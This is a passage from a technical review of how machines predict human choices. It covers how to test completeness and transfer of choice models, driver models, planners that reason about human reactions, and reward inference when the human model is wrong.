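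Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to the answers of 179 students in Zurich, who named the sure sum they found as good as each of 50 gambles. To estimate the irreducible error, they used a lookup table that predicts each person's answer as the average of other people's answers to the same gamble. The mean squared error was 103.81 for a baseline that predicts the expected value, 67.38 for prospect theory and 65.58 for the table. Prospect theory was therefore (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 95 per cent complete, and expected utility 11 per cent. Prospect theory's typical error was 8.2 francs, and no formula with the same inputs could have brought it much below 8.1. A more accurate model would need information about the person, such as their answers to other gambles. A designer can thus use completeness to decide whether to look for a better formula or for more information about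 each user.

The result depends on which situations the tester includes. Fudenberg and colleagues also tested a model in which players of a game think different numbers of steps ahead. The model was about two-thirds complete in two sets of games, although it mispredicted 49 per cent of moves in the first and 44 per cent in the second, because the lookup table's error rate also fell, from 41 to 34 per cent. In games where one move was clearly best against a random opponent, the model was 97 per cent complete. A driver model would probably also score well if it were tested mostly on empty motorways.

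A lookup table needs data from many people in exactly the same situation. No two lane changes are identical, so the designer of a car has to average over similar ones or use the accuracy of the best available learning program as the ceiling. If that program falls far short of the best possible accuracy, the choice model will seem more complete than it is.

### Could the model have fitted anything?

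A model can also be nearly complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost any data. To find out, Fudenberg and colleagues measure its restrictiveness:

1. The researcher writes down basic conditions that any plausible data would meet, for example that people value a gamble more when its chance of the larger prize goes up.
2. A computer generates random answers that meet these conditions.
3. The researcher fits the model to the random answers and divides its remaining error by the baseline's error.
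4. After many repetitions, the average of these ratios is the restrictiveness.

A model that fits everything scores 0, and one that never improves on the baseline scores 1. Fudenberg and colleagues tested four versions of prospect theory on the 25 Zurich gambles that involved only gains:

| What the researcher can adjust | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Value curve, and shape and height of the weighting function | 95% | 0.29 |
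| Value curve and shape of the weighting function | 84% | 0.43 |
| Shape and height of the weighting function | 91% | 0.49 |
| Value curve only (expected utility) | 18% | 0.81 |

With all three parameters, the theory removed 71 per cent of the baseline's error even on random answers, so its 95 per cent on real ones is less impressive than it looks. Fixing the value curve lowers completeness by only four points and rules out much more. The exact figures depend on how the researcher generates the random answers. Small changes to the procedure moved the share of error left on random answers from 29 per cent to between 17 and 41 per cent.

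Flexibility does little harm when a designer has plenty of data from the setting where the machine will work. Without such data, the designer has to rely on parameter values from earlier studies. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) tests theories under that condition by drawing their parameters from the range of values in the literature instead of fitting them to the Zurich answers. Prospect theory kept 66 per cent of the completeness it had when fitted, and expected utility kept 85 per cent. Disappointment aversion, in which people give too little weight to the better prize, kept 3 per cent. The published parameter values excluded most of the behaviour the theories' formulas allowed, although the formulas themselves excluded little. A designer who borrows a theory should therefore check the source of its parameter values at least as carefully as its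 formula.

### Laboratory choices and online choices

A model can pass a test on new problems and still fail with different people. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the network of Bourgin and colleagues, trained copies of it on each of two datasets and tested them on both. One dataset was choices13k, which was collected online, and the other was from the 2015 prediction competition, whose participants were students in Israeli laboratories. The table gives squared errors multiplied by 100.

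| Network | Laboratory test data | Online test data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on BEAST, then on laboratory choices | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| The same, with guessing and decision noise added | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| Trained on online choices only | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| Trained on BEAST, then on online choices | 1.38 | 1.00 |

The laboratory network's typical error rose from about 7 percentage points on laboratory data to 17 on online data. The people in the two datasets must have behaved differently, because overfitting is an unlikely explanation. The networks predicted held-out problems from their own dataset well, and simpler learning programs also did worse on the other dataset.

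Thomas and colleagues had two networks, one trained on laboratory choices and one on online choices, predict the same problems, and looked for features that explained where the predictions disagreed. The payoffs and probabilities explained 12 per cent of the variance in the disagreement. Adding simple summaries, such as the difference in expected value, raised this to 49 per cent, and adding psychological features raised it to 58 per cent. The most informative features all measured how much better one gamble was than the other.

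The clearest cases are problems in which one gamble dominates the other, meaning that it gives at least as high a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a higher chance for some amounts. For example, the dominant gamble might pay $96 with a probability of 90 per cent, $14 with 5 per cent and $12 with 5 per cent, while the other pays $96 with 85 per cent, $90 with 5 per cent and $12 with 10 per cent. In the laboratory, between 84 and 100 per cent of people picked the dominant gamble in nearly all such problems. Online, the range was 62 to 97 per cent.

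Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online choices were simply noisier. They assumed that a share g of the online workers guess and that the rest choose as the students did, but less reliably. If p is the laboratory network's prediction, then

online prediction = 0.5g + (1 − g)q, where ln(q / (1 − q)) = f × ln(p / (1 − p))

The best-fitting values were 0.276 for g and 0.62 for f. If 95 per cent of students would choose an option, the factor f lowers this to 86 per cent, and the guessers lower it further, to 76 per cent. Under a softmax rule with two options, the logarithm on the right is beta times the difference in value, so multiplying it by 0.62 is the same as lowering beta by 38 per cent.

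Correcting the model with these two numbers cut the error on the online test data from 2.77 to 1.53, which closed more than half of the gap to the networks trained on online choices. However, Thomas and colleagues fitted the two numbers to online data, and the correction almost tripled the error on laboratory data, so it describes how the online participants chose and is not a better theory of choice in general.

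It is also unclear why the online workers' choices were noisier. These workers were Americans who received $0.75 and a small bonus for 20 problems. The students received 45 shekels on average for 30 problems, with more trials on each. Country, pay and practice could all have contributed. Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that laboratory participants also often ignore instructions, and that online workers did better than them on one attention check.

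Noisy data can still be the right data for a designer. Visitors to a shopping site may be just as careless as online workers, and Saxena and colleagues found a similar share of random choices among real job applicants. But a model fitted to such data will underestimate how reliably a careful person, such as a patient choosing a treatment, chooses a much better option. Even the mistake rate that Peterson and colleagues' mixture of theories learned for choices where one gamble is plainly better may partly reflect these workers' inattention. A sensible precaution is to ask a small sample of the intended users some questions with an obvious answer, then re-estimate the model's guessing rate and noise level without retraining the rest of it.

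### New people or new situations

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) ran a broader transfer test, using data from 14 papers in which 44 groups of participants had put a value on gambles. They compared expected utility and prospect theory with two learning programs that use no theory. When they fitted and tested the models within a single group, both programs beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 6 per cent larger than that of one of the programs, a random forest.

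The researchers then fitted each model to one group and used it to predict another. They divided its error by the lowest error of any of the models when fitted directly to the second group. In the worst 5 per cent of transfers, this ratio was above 2.62 for prospect theory and above 6.42 for the random forest.

The random forest transferred poorly because the gambles were new, not because the people were. Thirty of the groups came from a single study that used almost the same 27 gambles in 30 countries, and among these groups the transfer errors of the theories and the programs were indistinguishable. Andrews and colleagues give an example of why new gambles matter. If people value an even chance of 10 or nothing at 3, a decision tree trained only on this answer predicts 3 for every gamble. That includes a gamble that pays 20 with a probability of 10 per cent and otherwise 10, so the prediction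 is less than the worst outcome. Expected utility, fitted to the same answer, predicts just under 11 for that gamble.

The gap narrowed when the models could learn from three groups instead of one. A model that includes theory can do much better, as BEAST-GB did in new experiments. A company that takes an unchanged product to a new country may therefore lose little by using a purely learned model, but it has a stronger reason to use theory if it redesigns the product.

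### One person and the average

Suppose half of all people always choose A and the other half always choose B. A model that gives every person a 50 per cent chance of choosing A predicts the group's choice rate exactly, and a shop could use it to decide how much of each to stock. But the model does not help a robot that has to fetch A or B before a particular person asks, because the robot will be wrong half the time.

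In another population, everyone tosses a coin before each choice. The choice rates are the same, but a robot can never predict these people's choices better than chance, whereas in the first population it can predict a person's choices after watching them once. A test that uses only group rates cannot distinguish the two populations, so the tester has to show the model each person's first choice and score its prediction of the second. The best possible negative log-likelihood is 0 in the first population and 0.69 in the second. Thomas and colleagues' data contain only group rates, so we can't tell from them whether a quarter of the workers always guessed or every worker guessed a quarter of the time.

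Real differences between people can be large. Einsiedler found that the Zurich students' answers for a 95 per cent chance of 20 francs averaged 15.16 francs but ranged from 1 to 20. Expected utility and disappointment aversion predicted a single student's answers less accurately than a rule that used no information about that student.

A constructed example in the same paper shows how fitting a model to the average can make it worse at describing a population. A theory with one parameter, fitted to the average, was 78 per cent complete at predicting the average but only 34 per cent complete at describing people who differ. When the parameter varied from person to person, these figures became 66 and 62 per cent. A planner that deals with one person at a time usually needs the varied version, because it can start with the whole range of parameter values and narrow it by Bayes' rule as it observes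 the person's choices.

### Replaying recordings and letting the model act

Most tests of choice models, including most tests of Centaur, replay recorded behaviour. After each prediction, the test continues from what the person actually did, so a mistake never affects the next prediction. But when a model drives a simulated car, each mistake changes the situation it must predict from next, and small errors can lead it into situations that none of its data cover.

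For example, suppose a driver model makes a bad prediction in 1 per cent of familiar situations, and that one bad prediction puts the car in unfamiliar situations, where every later prediction is bad too. In a replay of 100 steps, the tester will see one bad prediction on average. If the model drives the car for 100 steps, it will make about 37 on average. This is an extreme case, because real models can sometimes recover, but the tester could not detect the problem from a replay.

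Recorded people cannot react. If a car driven by the model pulls out in front of a recorded car, the recorded car carries on, although a real driver would have braked. Both the model and the machine have to respond if the tester is to see how they affect each other. But then there is no record of what a person would have done at each step, so the tester has to compare overall patterns, such as crash rates, the gaps between cars and how often drivers give way.

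Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, ran a test that lies between the two. They let a driver model steer by itself among cars that followed their recorded paths. The model came from work by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues on cars that plan around their effect on other drivers. In the model, a driver maximises a weighted sum of four terms: speed, position in the lane, staying on the road and distance from other cars. An inverse model learns the weights from a real driver's behaviour.

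Siebinga and colleagues argue that no single distance error can validate such a model. A simulated car that hits a vehicle in the next lane may be only a metre or two from where the human driver was, so it would score well while predicting a crash that never happened. They propose a test in three steps:

1. Choose recordings of real traffic that match the machine's intended use, preferably made without the drivers' knowledge, and extract every example of the relevant manoeuvre.
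2. Check whether the model carries out the same manoeuvre as the person.
3. Where the manoeuvre is plausible, check whether the model performs it as people do, for example with similar gaps.

The recordings came from drones above German motorways and contained 5,581 suitable lane changes to the left. The procedure that learns the weights failed for 2,302 of them. Siebinga and colleagues created a simulated driver from each of the other 3,279 and put it back into the situation it had learned from.

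| What happened | Simulated drivers | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 40.2% | 100% |
| Hit another vehicle | 26.7% | 0% |
| Stayed behind the car in front | 18.1% | 0% |
| Left the road | 15.0% | 0% |

The conditions were favourable, since every simulated driver also knew exactly where the surrounding cars would go. Those that did change lanes were on average 0.85 seconds behind the car in front when they changed, compared with 1.05 seconds for the human drivers, and were closing in on it much faster.

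Many of the crashes happened because the model's distance term has a fixed shape that doesn't match how people change lanes. People often move into the left lane closer to another car than the term predicts, and the inverse model can fit this behaviour only by giving very little weight to avoiding collisions. The simulated driver then gains nothing by changing lanes, so it stays where it is and runs into the car in front. Siebinga and colleagues therefore expect little benefit from more data. They recommend replacing distance with a measure that human drivers seem to use, such as the time left before a collision.

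The study is strong evidence against this version of the model but weaker evidence against the general approach. The simulated drivers planned five steps ahead, as in the original work, but each step was one frame of video, so their plans covered only a fifth of a second. At motorway speed that is about six metres, hardly enough to plan a lane change. The surrounding cars could not brake or make room, which may have caused some of the collisions. The study also did not measure how much of the failure came from errors building up over time.

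Siebinga and colleagues also did not put the model into a self-driving car's planner, so they could not say how much error would be acceptable. They suggest that designers find this limit by adding known errors to the planner's predictions and checking whether it still drives safely. The limit will differ between planners. A planner may accelerate into danger if the model wrongly predicts that a driver will stay in lane, and may drive too cautiously if the model predicts that everybody will tailgate. A designer who uses the model only as a training partner for an assistant can judge the model by how well the trained assistant works.

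### Prediction without explanation

Siebinga and colleagues could trace the crashes to one term because their model has only four. A large neural network with the same crash rate would have been much harder to diagnose. Reichman and colleagues argue that the difficulty is more than a shortcoming of today's tools, because finding an accurate predictor can be much easier than finding one people can understand.

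Suppose a buyer looks at a car's yes-or-no features, such as whether it is electric, white or below a certain price. A readable rule would consist of a list of the features that matter and the number of them a car must have. A predictor can instead give each feature any weight. If some set of weights fits the data perfectly, a computer can find one quickly. Finding a list that fits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. With 40 features, there are about a trillion possible lists. A designer might therefore have a very accurate model but no practical way to turn it into a readable one.

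Reichman and colleagues describe similar obstacles for neural networks. It can be intractable to find out whether a small network would fit the same data as a large one. It is also hard to verify that improving an option never lowers the network's predicted probability that it will be chosen, which someone using the network to set prices would want to know.

These results concern the worst case, and real choice data may be easier to fit. Reichman and colleagues note that computers can efficiently fit some standard theories of how people value delayed rewards. Peterson and colleagues found a mixture of theories that predicted as well as their unconstrained network, and Binz and colleagues turned some of Centaur's predictions into a short formula. Still, a simple and accurate explanation may not exist, since people's choices depend on many things at once.

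A designer needs an explanation most when the machine will create situations that nobody has recorded, but also needs one when the machine infers people's goals. The inverse model in the driving study explained real lane changes by inferring that careful drivers didn't care about crashing, and a car that used this inference would treat those drivers as dangerous. A website that shows similar pages to similar visitors, and checks its predictions against new choices every day, can use a model that nobody understands.

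## Machines that plan around a predicted person

A planner, the program that chooses a machine's next moves, uses a forward model in a loop:

1. The planner proposes a plan for the machine, such as a few seconds of steering and acceleration.
2. The choice model predicts how the person will respond to this plan.
3. The planner scores the joint outcome with the machine's reward.
4. The planner changes the plan slightly in the direction that raises the score and goes back to step 2, until no small change helps.
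5. The machine carries out only the first step of the plan.
6. The machine observes what the person really did, and the planner starts again from the new situation.

The last two steps limit the damage from a wrong prediction. Dragan describes an online experiment in which 234 people each worked with a simulated robot on travelling salesman puzzles, where the two had to visit a set of targets between them as quickly as possible. The robot's crude choice model assumed that the person would follow whatever plan was best for the pair. Pairs finished significantly faster when the robot replanned after each target the person reached than when it kept to its first plan and people with a different plan had to adapt. Replanning is less useful when a wrong prediction can suddenly cause serious harm, such as a collision, before the planner can correct it.

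### A nested optimisation

Let x be the current situation, u_R the machine's plan, and u_H the person's actions over the same period. R_R and R_H are the total rewards of the machine and the person. In the version for driving, the choice model assumes that the person does whatever brings the highest reward, given the machine's plan:

u_H*(u_R) = argmax R_H(x, u_R, u_H), over all u_H

The machine's plan is then the best response to this model:

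u_R* = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R)), over all u_R

Here argmax means the choice that gives the highest value. The first problem sits inside the second, which makes this a nested optimisation.

In a simplified example, a car edges u metres towards the next lane and a driver there slows down by h. The driver dislikes braking and dislikes being close to the car, so let the driver's reward be R_H = −h² − (2u − h)². This is highest at h = u, so the driver slows down by one unit for every metre the car moves. The car benefits from the gap that opens but is penalised for leaving its lane, so let its reward be R_R = 4h − u². A planner that predicts the driver's response substitutes h = u and gets 4u − u², which is highest at u = 2. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle takes h as fixed, so only the −u² term depends on u, and the car stays in its lane.

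The difference shows up in the slope that the planner follows in step 4:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + ∂R_R/∂u_H × du_H*/du_R

The first term is the direct effect of changing the plan, and the second is the effect through the person's response. At u = 0 in the toy example, the first term is 0 and the second is 4 × 1 = 4, so edging over is beneficial.

The nested problem takes a lot of computation because every change to the machine's plan requires a new prediction, and each prediction is itself an optimisation. If the planner compares 1,000 plans and each prediction takes 1,000 trial calculations, the car needs a million calculations before each move. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) is one paper that had to simplify the problem for this reason. It lets each autonomous car consider its influence on a single human driver and treats everybody else's actions as fixed.

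*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) drops the second term of the slope from its short-range planner, which in the toy example would leave the car in its lane. A coarser, long-range planner compensates for this. In a simulated overtaking task, the car with only the short-range planner accelerated and then braked to stay behind the human driver. With the long-range planner added, the car got past, using a strategy that included tailgating to make the driver change lanes. The computation can also be done in advance. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues trained driving policies against simulated drivers, so the policies could select an action on the road without solving a nested problem.

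The nested form also simplifies the person. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) points out that this form assumes turn-taking, in which the car plans first and the driver knows the whole plan and treats it as fixed. Real drivers see only what the car has done so far, and they may try to influence it in turn. Modelling both sides fully would mean solving a game in which the car predicts a driver who is predicting the car. Dragan's reasons for not doing this are that the game takes too much computation, that it usually has many equilibria when the two rewards differ, and that people don't make everyday decisions by solving games.

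### Cars that plan on a driver's reaction

Sadigh and colleagues built the best-known planner of this kind in 2016. They learned the driver's reward in advance and kept it fixed while the car planned. The optimisation led the car to merge in front of people to slow them down, to block two lanes so that a driver would move to a third, and to back up slightly at a junction so that the other driver would go first.

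However, *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* notes that the researchers wrote the desired effects on the driver into the car's reward, for example by including a penalty that grew with the square of the human's speed. The designers chose the goal of slowing the driver down, and the optimisation found a way to do it. If the car's reward covers only its own progress and avoiding collisions, the planner does not account for how much it delays anyone else. The paper calls this a selfish baseline and proposes a joint reward that also includes the human driver's reward.

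The researchers tested the planner with people in a driving simulator. According to Dragan, the car earned a significantly higher reward than one that treated the driver as an obstacle. This is evidence that the manoeuvres worked on real people, at least in a simulator, but the car's reward doesn't measure whether the drivers were comfortable with them. Simulated drivers based on the same kind of model often crashed when Siebinga and colleagues put them into recorded traffic. The planner may have worked anyway because it mainly needed to predict that drivers slow down when a car moves in front of them, and it could correct the details by replanning.

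In a longer study, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) again found that planning that accounted for a driver's reactions was more efficient than treating the driver as a moving obstacle. Their driver model allowed for random error.

More recent work treats influence as a question of safety as well as efficiency. *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya, 2025) starts from the harm that recommendation algorithms have done by unintentionally influencing people. The thesis develops controllers that account for a robot's influence on the people around it, so that the robot can steer an encounter towards a safer outcome. The forward model then becomes part of the safety case, and a controller whose safety depends on a person stepping aside needs a much more accurate model than one that uses the prediction only to save a few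 seconds.

### Robots that expect people to avoid risk

The driver in Sadigh and colleagues' model knows exactly what will follow from each action. Real drivers often have to gamble, for instance on whether a yellow light will turn red before they reach it. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) compared two models of such choices. One, which they call noisy rationality, combines expected reward with the softmax choice rule, and the other combines prospect theory with the same rule.

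In an online survey, 30 Americans imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would make them late, which also carried a fine. The researchers varied the chance of a red light (5 or 95 per cent), how they described this chance, and whether people had only eight seconds to decide. Most people stopped in every condition, even though accelerating had the higher expected reward when the chance of a red light was 5 per cent. When one option was far better than the other, 93 per cent of choices were optimal.

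The researchers measured accuracy by the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual choices, where lower is better. Prospect theory scored −5.7 and noisy rationality −3.3. If these are natural logarithms, the divergence was typically about eleven times smaller under prospect theory. All of this advantage came from the 5 per cent condition, since the two models were equally accurate at 95 per cent, where people chose the better option.

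This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kwon and colleagues scored each model on the same choices they had fitted it to. Noisy rationality can't predict that most people will take the worse option, while prospect theory has enough parameters to match almost any split between two options. It would have been fairer to fit both models to some gambles and score them on others.

A car that assumed noisy rationality would also have made a harmless mistake here, because it would have expected the other driver to go through the yellow light. It would have waited before turning left and lost a little time. The dangerous case is a driver who speeds up when stopping is the better choice. Kwon and colleagues tested that case only with simulated drivers, and prospect theory again fitted them better.

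In the second task, a person and a robot arm stacked five cups into a tower, and the person chose between two designs. The stable tower never fell and earned 20 points. The unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. In an online survey of 50 people, most chose the stable tower. Prospect theory, fitted to their answers, had a log divergence of −8.7, compared with −1.3 for noisy rationality.

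It is tempting to conclude that the robot needed only a standard formula from behavioural economics. But with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the formula predicts the wrong tower unless the designer also moves the reference point:

| Model | Value of stable tower | Value of unstable tower | Predicted favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected points | 20 | 21 | Unstable |
| Prospect theory, counting from 0 points | 14.0 | 15.7 | Unstable |
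| Prospect theory, counting from 20 points | 0 | −8.0 | Stable |

In the middle row, the weighting function raises the 20 per cent chance of success to 26 per cent, which makes the gamble more attractive. In the last row, the person already thinks of the 20 points as hers, so a collapse counts as a loss. Kwon and colleagues measured gains and losses from zero, as in the middle row, and got the right prediction by fitting the parameters to people's choices in this task.

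They then had ten people build towers with the real robot. After ten practice trials, each person built one tower with each version. People chose the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. The noisy rationality version predicted they would choose the unstable one, so it often reached for the cup the person wanted and had to replan. With the prospect theory version, people finished significantly faster and the robot's hand travelled a significantly shorter distance. They also felt the work was more efficient. Their preference for this robot narrowly missed statistical significance.

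The experiment, which had only ten participants, shows that a robot can be a better partner when it predicts people's choices better. It does not show that the prediction had to come from prospect theory. Most people in the survey had chosen the stable tower, and a robot that assumed most people would build it would probably have done as well. The theory would have an advantage over that assumption if the robot still reached for the right cup after the points or the chance of collapse changed. The robot would also need the new values, since both models take rewards and probabilities as given.

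### When the person stops fitting the model

Any choice model will sometimes fail to explain a person's behaviour. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) propose that the robot keep checking the model against the person's recent actions. They use a softmax rule but interpret beta differently. A low beta can mean that the robot's model is missing something, such as an obstacle or a destination, even if the person is acting rationally.

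One example is a small drone crossing a room where someone is walking. The person moves at about one metre per second and the drone at a quarter of that, so it can't dodge at the last moment. The model of the person assumes she wants to reach a known goal by the shortest route. An action's value is minus the length of the step, minus the distance that would then remain to the goal.

Suppose she is three metres from the goal and can take a one-metre step forwards, left, right or back. The values are −3 for forwards, −4.16 for either side and −5 for back. To keep the example small, let beta be either 2 or 0.1, and let the drone's belief that it is 2 start at 0.8. She steps left to avoid a coffee spill that the drone doesn't know about. The softmax rule gives this step a probability of 0.081 if beta is 2 and 0.247 if it is 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the new belief in the higher beta is

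(0.8 × 0.081) / (0.8 × 0.081 + 0.2 × 0.247) ≈ 0.57

The predictions for a person in the same position then change as follows:

| Next step | Before the sidestep | After the sidestep |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 71% | 59% |
| Left | 11% | 15% |
| Right | 11% | 15% |
| Back | 6% | 11% |

The predictions of where she will be now cover a wider area. The planner rejects any point on the drone's path where the chance of being too close to her is above 1 per cent, so the drone has to avoid more of the room. If she goes back to walking straight towards the goal, the probability of the higher beta rises again and the drone can fly closer to her.

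The method has to give old evidence less weight over time. In the example, each sidestep multiplies the odds in favour of the lower beta by about three. If the person had walked straight long enough to raise the belief in the higher beta to 0.9999, the lower one would become more likely only after nine sidesteps. Fisac and colleagues therefore shift the belief back towards an even spread after each observation and before the next. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) similarly resets the belief to its starting value with a small probability at each step. It also lets the designer set the lower beta according to how much unexpected behaviour the robot should guard against.

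Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a drone flying among them. They compared their method, which tracked about ten values of beta, with methods that fixed beta at 0.05 or 10.

| What the model lacked | Distance from the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Similar for all three drones | Similar for all three |
| A coffee spill on the person's route | Adaptive drone almost always safe, both others came closer | Adaptive drone fastest |
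| One of three destinations | Similar for all three | Adaptive drone faster by several seconds |

A constantly cautious drone, with beta fixed at 0.05, made large detours but was no safer than one that adapted. The tests replayed recorded walks, so the people could not react to the drone, and the model also assumes that they won't. That assumption suits a small drone designed to stay out of people's way, but not a merging car, whose plan depends on the other driver's reaction.

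More cautious, wider predictions leave fewer paths below the 1 per cent limit, and in a narrow corridor there may be none. The robot then has to wait until the person has gone. A designer can raise the limit to keep the robot moving, but at greater risk.

The limit is also less strict than it sounds. To save computation, Fisac and colleagues treat the risk at a path's most dangerous moment as the risk of the whole path. Suppose a path has a 1 per cent risk at each of ten moments. If the same possible movement by the person accounts for the risk at all ten, the total risk is 1 per cent. If the ten risks are independent, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10 per cent. They acknowledge that the shortcut is optimistic and rely on replanning to catch a growing risk before the drone reaches it.

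A falling beta shows that the model fits badly, but not why. If someone walks briskly to a desk that isn't on the drone's list of destinations, the planner treats them as if they were wandering at random, and its predictions spread in all directions instead of toward the desk. Fisac and colleagues therefore also let the robot infer beta and the destination together, though the destination must already be on its list.

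### Planning when the goal is unknown

To plan around someone with an unknown goal, a machine first has to run its choice model backwards, as in the merging example at the beginning. This gives it a belief b(θ) over possible goals θ, and the planner can then weigh each goal by its current belief:

u_R* = argmax Σ_θ b(θ) × R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R, θ)), over all u_R

The inner prediction now has to be made for every possible goal, which multiplies the cost of planning.

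A machine can also act in order to learn. Sadigh and colleagues give the car a reward for reducing its uncertainty about the driver, added to a weighted reward for reaching its destination:

reward = H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + λ × r_goal

H is the entropy of the belief, which is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when the car is certain. Suppose a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If the car stays in its lane, both kinds of driver carry on as before and the car learns nothing. If it edges over, attentive drivers brake nine times in ten and distracted ones twice in ten. The expected entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.60, so the manoeuvre scores 0.40 before counting its effect on the journey. In the 2018 study, cars that probed gained significantly more information than cars that only watched. One inched forward at a junction to see whether the other driver would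 yield.

Errors in the choice model lead to errors in what the car learns by probing. If distracted drivers actually brake as often as attentive ones, the car will classify every driver who brakes as attentive.

A machine can also misinterpret a choice if it is wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice a cheaper, larger one. Suppose a robot's model predicts that nine in ten people who like flashy packaging would choose the expensive bag, but only one in ten people who want good value would. If the robot starts with even odds and assumes that she saw both bags, it will put the probability that she likes flashy packaging at 90 per cent. If it correctly assumed that she saw only one bag, it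 would learn nothing from her choice and stay at 50 per cent.

Freedman and colleagues simulated many such mistakes on small grids, with a robot that had to learn how much a person minded crossing lava. The typical mistake made no difference to the robot's behaviour. The worst results came when the robot wrongly assumed that the person had considered the best option and also overlooked some options she had considered. The robot could then infer the opposite of her real goal. In a more lifelike case, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed she had also rejected a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal. Its plan earned 0.67 less than one based on the correct inference, where reaching the goal was worth 2.

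### How accurate the choice model has to be

No choice model is exactly right, and a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any choice model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the model's error, however small, they could construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the model's predictions by no more than that limit but whose goal the machine gets badly wrong. The result holds when actions can vary continuously, as the angle of a steering wheel can.

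The construction concentrates the model's error in the actions the machine observes. Suppose a person acts almost as the model predicts, but is a billion times more likely than predicted to choose an action in one window, which covers a trillionth of the whole range. She will choose an action in this window only about once in a thousand times, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her behaviour and the model is only about 0.02. But if the machine's only data is an action in that window, and only someone with her goal has this quirk, the machine will attribute the action to some other goal.

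Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely in practice. They also proved a more reassuring result under an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as the goal changes in some direction, it can't become more likely again as the goal changes further in the same direction. Let θ* be the true goal and θ̃ the inferred one, both written as lists of numbers. Then

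average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

where c measures how strongly the assumption holds. The average divergence is over situations that the person really gets into, so the model can be wrong elsewhere without making the bound worse.

The bound is linear in the squared error. If c is 4 and the divergence is 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.01 on average, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. To halve the typical error that the bound allows, a designer has to reduce the divergence to a quarter of its value.

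A linear bound can still be weak. Hong and colleagues also derived a bound on the divergence that results when people misjudge how their actions affect the world. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 (each step of delay reduces a reward by 1 per cent), their formula multiplies the misjudgement by 80,000, which is too large for the bound to serve as a guarantee. The assumption of log-concavity also fails in some simple navigation problems, and a designer who doesn't notice will rely on a bound that doesn't apply.

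Their experiments gave more encouraging results than the formula. In three grid worlds and three versions of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the controls or were still learning. Each time, small errors in the choice model led to small errors in the inferred goal. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and used behaviour cloning to train a policy to imitate them. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the imitation policy, the inferred landing site moved closer to the real one.

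This test used the imitation policy in place of real people, and the model improved by becoming more like that policy. Adding loss aversion to a driver model is not guaranteed to make it more like real drivers.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked how much accuracy a machine loses in inferring people's goals if it assumes the softmax rule when people make systematic mistakes. They simulated people who were short-sighted, too optimistic, loss-averse or overconfident about their control of events, because they could not have known real people's true goals. Treating the simulated people as noisily rational often led to worse beliefs about their goals than making no inference at all.

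In one grid world, a person who can see only a few steps ahead walks to a small nearby reward and misses a larger one further away. A machine that assumes she follows the softmax rule infers that she values the two rewards about equally.

When the machine had the right model of a person's mistakes, however, the mistakes could make her goal easier to infer. A perfectly rational person choosing between two options picks the better one whether it is better by 1 or by 3, so her choice doesn't reveal how strongly she prefers it. A softmax person with a beta of 1 picks it 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 95 per cent in the second, so a machine that watches her for long enough can tell the two cases apart.

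Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated merge, where a machine had to work out which of four sets of preferences a driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars, but one who planned only three or five would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed.

| Steps the driver planned ahead | Log loss with the correct model | Typical probability given to the true preferences |
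|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The score in the last row is no better than the 1.39 from spreading belief evenly over the four sets. In small random decision problems, every kind of mistake except loss aversion made goals easier to infer at some strength.

These results are compatible with Hong and colleagues' bound, because treating a short-sighted driver as noisily rational is a large error in the choice model. They also suggest that designers should focus on identifying roughly the right kind of mistake before measuring its exact strength. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, a machine that assumed the right kind of mistake but the wrong strength still inferred goals much better than one that assumed the softmax rule. So did a machine that assumed people discount future rewards too heavily when they actually ignored everything beyond a fixed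 number of steps.

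## Training teammates and assistants with simulated people

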